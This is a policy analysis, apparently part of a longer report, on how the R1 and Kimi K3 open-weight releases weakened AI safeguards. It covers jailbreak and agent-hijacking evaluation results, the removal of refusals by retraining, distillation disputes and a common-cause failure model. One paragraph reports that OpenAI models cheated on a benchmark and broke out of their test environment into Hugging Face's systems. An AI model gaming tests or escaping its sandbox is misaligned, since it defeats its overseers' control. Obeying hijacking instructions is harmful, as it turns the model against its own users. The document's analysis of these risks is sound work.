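Goldstein and Salib had argued in early 2025 that a close contest should make both sides want an agreement, and these talks fit that prediction. However, the talks came twenty months after R1, and nobody involved has publicly attributed them to it. They have so far produced little that either side could check. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the meeting included this.

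## Safeguards that depend on controlling the model

Safety tests are most useful when someone can still act on the results. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the two cases. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

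### What a developer gives up

Withdrawing a model is one of several protections that depend on where the weights are. The table draws on Casper and colleagues and on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Protection | On the developer's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
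|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Work in every conversation | Still present, but further training can remove them |
| Filters on questions and answers | Work in every conversation | Work only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer can spot patterns of abuse | Developer sees nothing |
| Customer checks and suspensions | Developer can shut people out | There is no account to suspend |
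| Labels on AI-generated content | Developer can add them | User can leave them out |
| Repair and withdrawal | Reach all users at once | Old copies keep working |

The model's refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the download, and they are fragile. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to switch off safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

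Open-weight models were available before R1. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B six months earlier, and DeepSeek had published V3 in December. People had also already used open weights to cause harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

R1 gave open models reasoning close to the best available. DeepSeek's paper on R1 warns that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* pointed out in January 2025 that the best open model could never again be worse than R1, and that a version of R1 without its safeguards would also be permanently available.

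Few people can run R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 weaken that barrier because more people can run them. One with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1.

R1 was probably not dangerous enough for the loss of control to matter much at first, since OpenAI did not yet consider even its own best models capable of severe harm. By August this was less clear. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. An updated R1 from May 2025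 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss. On this measure, gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download, but if every developer reasons this way, the capability of downloadable models can keep rising without any single release seeming to matter.

### How well R1 resisted misuse

The first alarming result came within two weeks of R1's release. Fortune (2025) reported that Cisco researchers had tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. R1 blocked none of the harmful requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time.

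The peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper contains a more informative test. The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

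DeepSeek's models were tested with and without the filter the company runs on its own service. The filter checks each conversation for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3, which decides whether to retract the answer. The figures are percentages of answers the judge rated unsafe.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights only | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
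| V3, weights only | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open weights) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks by a factor of 20, but it does not come with the weights. With the filter on, R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak attempts and also 27.3% of the ordinary questions, including some it could have answered safely.

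DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter was moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o. That comparison is fair for ordinary questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. The paper urges anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter, but DeepSeek can't make them do it.

R1 also did much worse than V3, although both were trained from the same base model. Something in R1's additional training seems to have made it easier to persuade. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, held up about as well as GPT-4o, so open weights alone don't make a model this weak.

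These results came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek took some of the comparison scores in the paper from an outside website in April 2025, three months after publishing the weights, though it may have run other tests earlier.

CAISI, the American testing centre, published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared R1, the May update R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Besides finding that DeepSeek trailed in capability, it measured two weaknesses:

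- Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that tried to divert them from the user's task. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

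R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Hijacking also endangers different people than jailbreaking does, because it harms an honest user instead of helping a malicious one.

The evaluation had a political purpose, since the commerce secretary used it to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its 94% is fairly close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek itself measured for R1 without the filter, although the two tests used different questions and different versions of the model.

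Chinese open models have improved since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under public jailbreaks, and that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI had it develop software exploits as an agent, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI calls such results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model, since someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

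### What the bans could reach

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. US agencies including the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek's products.

These bans dealt with a real problem, which is that text typed into the app goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the Chinese government may be able to demand it. An official who pastes in a draft contract, for example, has sent it abroad. Blocking the app stops that, and a regulator can enforce a block because the app has an owner, a server and an app store listing.

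A copy of the weights on a computer in Milan has none of these. It need not send anything to China, which avoids most of the privacy problem, but it also lacks DeepSeek's filter. The governments therefore restricted the version of R1 that gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of jailbreak attempts and had no way to restrict the version that gave them to 85.9%. The bans targeted the right version for protecting privacy but did nothing about misuse.

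American politicians treated the two problems as one. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped CAISI's evaluation would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. But banning DeepSeek from government devices would leave everyone else free to run the weights. By the time the evaluation came out, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST.

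### The case for open weights

Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, outsiders could test the model without its filter, which they can't usually do with a closed model. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools real attackers would use.

Open weights also help safety research. Some of this research requires access to a model's parameters to study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with making such work possible for independent researchers on a model near the frontier. R1 also showed its reasoning, unlike o1. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* calls this valuable because a reader can see where the model went wrong and salvage the useful part.

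However, R1 without its filter scored lower on six public safety benchmarks when DeepSeek's testers showed its reasoning (85.9% on average) than when they hid it (89.7%). Most of the difference came from one benchmark. DeepSeek says R1 did badly on it largely because it agreed to requests such as reproducing song lyrics. The reasoning can apparently contain things that the final answer leaves out.

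The political argument is about dependence on foreign companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud computing with AI chips, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101 cloud regions offering it. Most countries can't train a leading model, so they can either rent one from a foreign company or adapt a published one. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' records in-house, and nobody abroad can switch the model off.

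Gomes goes further and argues that restricting open models may make people less safe. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. He also notes that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of one through OpenAI's customisation service for less than 20 cents.

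The displacement argument is convincing for a model like R1, which thousands of people already had, because a ban would mostly have stopped only those willing to comply. It is much weaker for a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, because there is no unofficial copy to turn to until somebody publishes such a model. The survey shows that employees ignore rules about chatbots, not that restricting weights increases danger. OpenAI can also monitor or close its customisation service, but nobody can shut down a model that people have already downloaded.

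Gomes wants to move control into the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running. That would take years, since existing chips lack the feature. Tse and colleagues propose that developers test open models more strictly before release, because no later protection can make up for a mistake.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which removing risky biology texts from the training data left models with much less knowledge of the subject, even after someone tried to retrain them on it. One filtering method used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A different attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Casper and colleagues expect filtering to be harder for hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same skills.

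### Chinese models in American companies

Taboga observes that American companies responded to R1 partly by releasing their own open-weight models, most prominently gpt-oss. These gave American businesses an alternative, but many still chose Chinese models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

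That remark helped prompt an investigation by two House committees. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results on 20 November 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.
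- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had put 25 Chinese model families to use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models. In a July letter to DoorDash, two House committee chairmen acknowledged that competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation were among the reasons for choosing Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

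The chairmen's report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. DoorDash's evidence fits this comparison poorly. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could give up most of the others almost immediately. The comparison is more useful on traceability. Models are harder to trace than a radio on a mast, which has its maker's name on it, because a company can rename a model, retrain it and sell it inside another product.

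The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The models may still have hidden flaws or political slant, and many products may fail in the same way because they share a base model. If Moonshot AI corrects a fault, Cursor's users benefit only after Anysphere adopts the correction.

The report's most serious evidence is about cyberattacks. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen estimated that removing such a model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's restraint kept this ability out of public hands for about five months.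 Software makers could use that time to fix flaws, but Anthropic could not extend it.

The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to press accounts it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This doesn't prove open weights made the attacks possible, since DeepSeek also sells online access to its models.

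The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" naming the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bill of materials would have revealed what Composer 2 was built on. The ban would protect the networks it covers from flaws in Chinese models, but an attacker could still download those models and use them against the same networks.

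## The Kimi K3 release of July 2026 as a second test

Moonshot AI, which made the model on which Cursor's Composer 2 is built, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Customers could use it online immediately, and the company published the weights on 27 July. Like R1, K3 came as a surprise. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

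K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and uses 104 billion of them for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). It scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 92.6% for Fable 5 and 71.5% for R1. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3's price advantage was much smaller than that of R1, whose tokens had cost a twenty-seventh as much as o1's. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to do the same work. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running each model through the whole index, which was $2,437 for K3 and $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was 29% cheaper by this measure, but it wrote its answers at less than half the speed.

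The K3 release helps separate R1's effects from those of the change of government in January 2025. By July 2026 Trump had been in office for eighteen months, and his administration had even begun to restrict AI models. Gordon reports that it had temporarily put export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, and had at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. A reaction that depended on the change of government should not have recurred after K3, so if the reaction to R1 did recur, a strong Chinese model is a more likely cause.

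The test is less informative about reactions that did not recur, because K3 was a different kind of product and people had already experienced the R1 release.

### Two market falls of the same size

Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices changed around the two releases. He measured the change from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January 2025, and from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July 2026.

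| Index or company | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No figure | −35.1% |

Taboga interprets the first fall in share prices as a reaction to news about how much computing power AI needs, which is why chipmakers lost most. Moonshot did not claim that K3 was unusually cheap to train. Investors learned from its release that one more company could supply a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which most threatened companies selling similar models. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open models but lost little or even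 gained, which Taboga explains by their ability to rely on cloud services, phones and hundreds of millions of customers.

Taboga's caution about the January figures applies even more to July, when the earnings season overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He warns that either model's effect may have been larger than the fall in share prices, since other news may have pushed prices up.

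Subtracting the Nasdaq 100's fall from Nvidia's roughly adjusts for news that hit all technology shares. By this measure, Nvidia did 14 percentage points worse than the index in January 2025 and only 1.5 points worse in July 2026. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of dates, although the first window contains one day of trading, from a Friday's close to the following Monday's, and the second contains two.

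The Chinese half of the comparison is weaker. Zhipu and MiniMax went public in January 2026, so nobody can say how their shares would have reacted to R1. Chip shares as a group also fell nearly twice as much as the Nasdaq 100 in July. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports that some analysts questioned the American technology giants' spending on AI after K3, as others had after R1.

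### Demand for chips between the two releases

By July 2026, investors also had eighteen months of evidence suggesting that cheap models do not reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

Taboga also estimated traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in the week of 20 July 2026, about 109 times as many. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so these shares may overstate how much everyone else has switched.

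Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When a resource becomes more efficient to use, people often find so many new uses for it that they use more of it in total. Cheaper tokens led customers to buy more of them, and reasoning models and agents need more tokens for each task. Amodei had predicted this in January 2025. However, Nvidia's revenue might have grown just as fast without R1.

Nvidia's smaller fall has a second possible explanation besides Taboga's. Investors who had sold Nvidia in January 2025 and then watched its revenue nearly double had reason not to sell again, whatever Moonshot charged. Both explanations could be true, and only the release of another model as cheap for its time as R1 was, while investors still remember R1, could show which matters more.

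### The same argument against regulation

On 17 July, the day after K3's release, David Sacks wrote on X that the United States was "tying itself in knots" and that "this is how you lose the AI race". According to Axios, he was criticising bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests.

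Sacks had drawn the same lesson from R1, but then he was defending a repeal that Trump had already signed. This time he was trying to stop rules that did not yet exist, and he was no longer AI adviser, as he had been in 2025. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a change of government. It may depend on Sacks himself, who had held the same view for years, so his repeating it is weak evidence of how Washington as a whole responds to Chinese models. There is also little sign that he succeeded, since ten days later Amodei was still praising the administration for its recent moves towards testing models before release.

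Axios objected that American regulators have no control over what a Chinese company publishes, and Sacks did not answer the objection. It counts against rules that apply only to American models, because those rules would not stop the release of K3's weights. But it does not show that American models are safe enough to release without testing.

### Chips, sanctions and a paused subscription

K3 also revived the dispute about export controls. Analysts told Semafor that it showed the limits of the controls, much as Brookings had said of R1. Earlier in the year, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had explained the company's progress to the World Economic Forum by saying that a shortage of computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency".

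A White House official had a different explanation, that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. If the official was right, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement and little evidence of what a company can do without advanced chips. Moonshot's documentation states that it ran two of its benchmarks on H20s, which Nvidia designed to be legal in China, but testing a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

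Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings connects this shortage with the decision to publish the weights. A company that can't serve all its customers can still spread its model by letting cloud providers run it on their own chips, while still selling access itself. Chan thinks the chip controls make publishing models more attractive to Chinese laboratories, but don't fully explain why they do it. If so, the chip controls slow Chinese developers down but also encourage them to give up control over access to their models, and another safeguard depends on that control.

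Threats of sanctions were the newest part of the reaction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised them on 21 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Two days later, Caixin Global reports, he said that Chinese companies could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List if the government confirmed that they had stolen intellectual property. Americans need a licence to supply foreign firms on that list, which the Commerce Department maintains. Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. After R1, most bans had covered only DeepSeek's app or government devices.

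### The open letter

American companies had started to rely on those models, and they objected. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter, which does not mention China, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

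By the following Tuesday, 132 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to Caixin Global. OpenAI's signature is surprising because days earlier its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) found that a company's business usually predicts its position. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models to run, which explains why it led the campaign but doesn't make its argument wrong.

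Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that a ban would not reach the people who misuse models, since they "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

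Amodei's main disagreement with the letter was about who gains from wide access. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument that wide access helps defenders is strongest for software, where a company can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and fix it within days. Neither side had much evidence about biology, which is a reason to accept Amodei's suggestion that testers settle the question model by model.

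Both camps could cite an incident from that same month. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, models from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines instead. Any change in opinion about open weights in late July could be due as much to this break-in as to K3.

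### The distillation allegations

Officials based the threat of sanctions on a charge that dates back to R1. OpenAI reportedly suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If such training were the main explanation for Chinese progress, R1 and K3 would be evidence that American companies can't stop competitors from copying their models' abilities, and much weaker evidence that China can reach the frontier alone.

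The accusations became more specific in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' records.

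These numbers are large for the final stages of a model's training, though small beside the trillions of tokens used in its initial training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 selected answers in the later training of R1. Anthropic attributes more than four times that number of exchanges to Moonshot and less than a fifth of that number to DeepSeek. By Anthropic's count, copying Claude could have mattered a good deal for Moonshot and MiniMax and probably much less for DeepSeek.

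Taboga gives a technical reason to doubt that copying alone produces a strong agent. A model that imitates another learns what to do in the situations its teacher gets into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation the teacher never showed it. If it has a chance ε of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model has a 1% chance of error per step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 87% in a 200-step task. Trial-and-error training teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, but training on copied answers does not.

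The objection holds against simple copying, but Anthropic also describes other methods. It says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and that distillers collect tasks for trial-and-error training. In both cases the student model learns from its own attempts, while the American model grades them or supplies the tasks, so Taboga's formula does not apply.

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Fable 5. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the charge lacked any evidence and ignored how soon after the leading American models the Chinese ones had appeared (*Ministry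 of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

The timing argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can add a rival's outputs in the last weeks of training. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies advised American developers to detect such campaigns, alter the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another.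 They did not present these measures as a way to recover what the companies had already taken.

CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. That claim is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's published work. Nobody can learn how to engineer its mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention memory from a chatbot's answers, and other laboratories have made R1's training method work without OpenAI's outputs. Amodei's estimate was more modest: he wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal.

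China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Gordon partly supports the claim about American companies, reporting that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But the two cases differ, because a company that publishes its weights invites others to use them, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allowed people to train on its outputs, which Anthropic's terms forbid. The ministry also complained about those terms, which is a better argument than its claim that the cases are alike.

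If even part of the American account is true, keeping a model's weights on the company's own servers gives less protection than it seemed to in January 2025. The developer can still withdraw its model, but a few million of that model's answers may have passed some of its skill to another model that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic adds that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Which reactions came back

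| Safeguard layer | After R1 | After K3 | Did the reaction recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Strategists cut their estimates by a year or more | A model of Fable's class came about six months early | Yes, but smaller |
| Export controls | Doubts about their value, claims of smuggled chips | The same doubts and claims | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | European Commission questioned its own figure | No obvious counterpart | No |
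| Resistance to a race | Sacks argued against Biden's order | Sacks argued against approving models before release | Yes, with more opposition |
| Safety work | OpenAI promised earlier releases | British and American institutes tested K3 within a week | No clear sign of haste |
| Control over model access | Bans on DeepSeek's app | Talk of banning Chinese models and sanctioning their makers | Yes, and stronger |

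Estimates of the US lead over China had less room to fall in 2026 than in 2025, though people were already misremembering how large the lead had been. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described China as having been up to five years behind, but the gap on Epoch AI's index was 14 months in May 2024.

Laws based on training compute suited K3 better than R1, because K3 was much larger. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 104 billion parameters crosses the EU's threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3 was trained on. It would need about 160 trillion to cross California's. Even then, Moonshot might fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for California's heaviest duties. Caixin Global puts the company's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June 2026.

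Safety testing improved most between the two releases. CAISI published its evaluation of R1 more than eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. They tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. K3 completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never blocked its attempts. The institutes could warn software makers before the release but had no power to delay it.

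American developers responded with new models, as Altman had promised to do after R1. A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Some commentators suspected that laboratories hold back finished models to release in response to competitors, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. A model released within days must have been nearly ready, so its release date is weak evidence of whether anyone shortened the tests.

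The open opposition to racing was new. After R1, the case for slowing down had come mainly from scholars such as Goldstein and Salib. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Willison, 2026). They wanted government help to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The statement came twelve days after K3, but the Hugging Face break-in and the growing power of the companies' own models are at least as likely as K3 to have prompted it.

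The second test can't fully separate the effects of Chinese surprises from those of American politics. K3's release didn't coincide with an inauguration, but the same president and several of the same advocates were involved both times. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation five months before K3, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) shows that Kratsios was making the general charge by April, so people demanding sanctions had a case already prepared, which they didn't in January 2025. The two shocks are also connected. Other companies learned from R1 how to train reasoning models, and investors and officials learned how a Chinese release could affect them, so they had already responded to a similar shock when K3 came out.

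## How far the safeguards failed together

R1 and K3 each unsettled several safeguards at once. Safeguards that fail together protect people much less than safeguards that fail separately, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the difference.

Leave out the American lead, which is only loosely a safeguard, and five layers remain. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of failing in some future crisis, and that one failure makes no other more likely. The chance that all five fail is

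0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all five. That cause strikes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but the chance of losing all of them is now one in 50, about 2,000 times as high.

These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how often any of the layers fails, or what share of the failures has a common cause.

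### The beta-factor model

The calculation comes from reliability engineering, where K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975 as the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. Beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that come from the common cause. In the house with the burglar alarm, it would be the share of the alarm's failures that come from the blown fuse. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is approximately

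β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs. The second is the chance that every layer fails independently, which is about 0.000003 in the example and hardly matters.

| β | Chance that all five layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | The same |
| 1% | 0.001 | About 100 times |
| 10% | 0.01 | About 1,000 times |
| 20% | 0.02 | About 2,000 times |
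| 30% | 0.03 | About 3,000 times |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10,000 times |

Adding layers soon stops reducing the risk. With β at 20%, the probability that all layers fail together is 0.026 for two layers and 0.020 for five. Using fifty layers would not lower it further, but halving β would halve it.

For industrial equipment, 20% would be a bad score. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 that gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on their signals. An older checklist gives 30% to a system with the worst mark on every question. Systems score better when their components are physically separate and differ in design.

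Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe fitting. If solids plug the fitting, neither sensor can detect dangerous pressure. They divide such a cause into a root cause, here the solids, and a coupling factor, the shared fitting that exposes both sensors to it. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, similarly distinguishes external events from shared vulnerabilities. In the DeepSeek episode, the root cause would be a sudden fall in the apparent cost of building a good model. The coupling factor would be the habit of using computing power as a stand-in for capability.

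### Where the model fits policy badly

Fleming's model applies to identical components. When components differ, engineers can use an average failure rate, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are similar. The failure rates of a customs inspection and a diplomatic norm are unlikely to be similar.

In the model, failure is also all or nothing, and every component fails whenever the common cause occurs. No layer failed completely after R1. Export controls still kept most of the best chips out of China, and testers still evaluated AI models.

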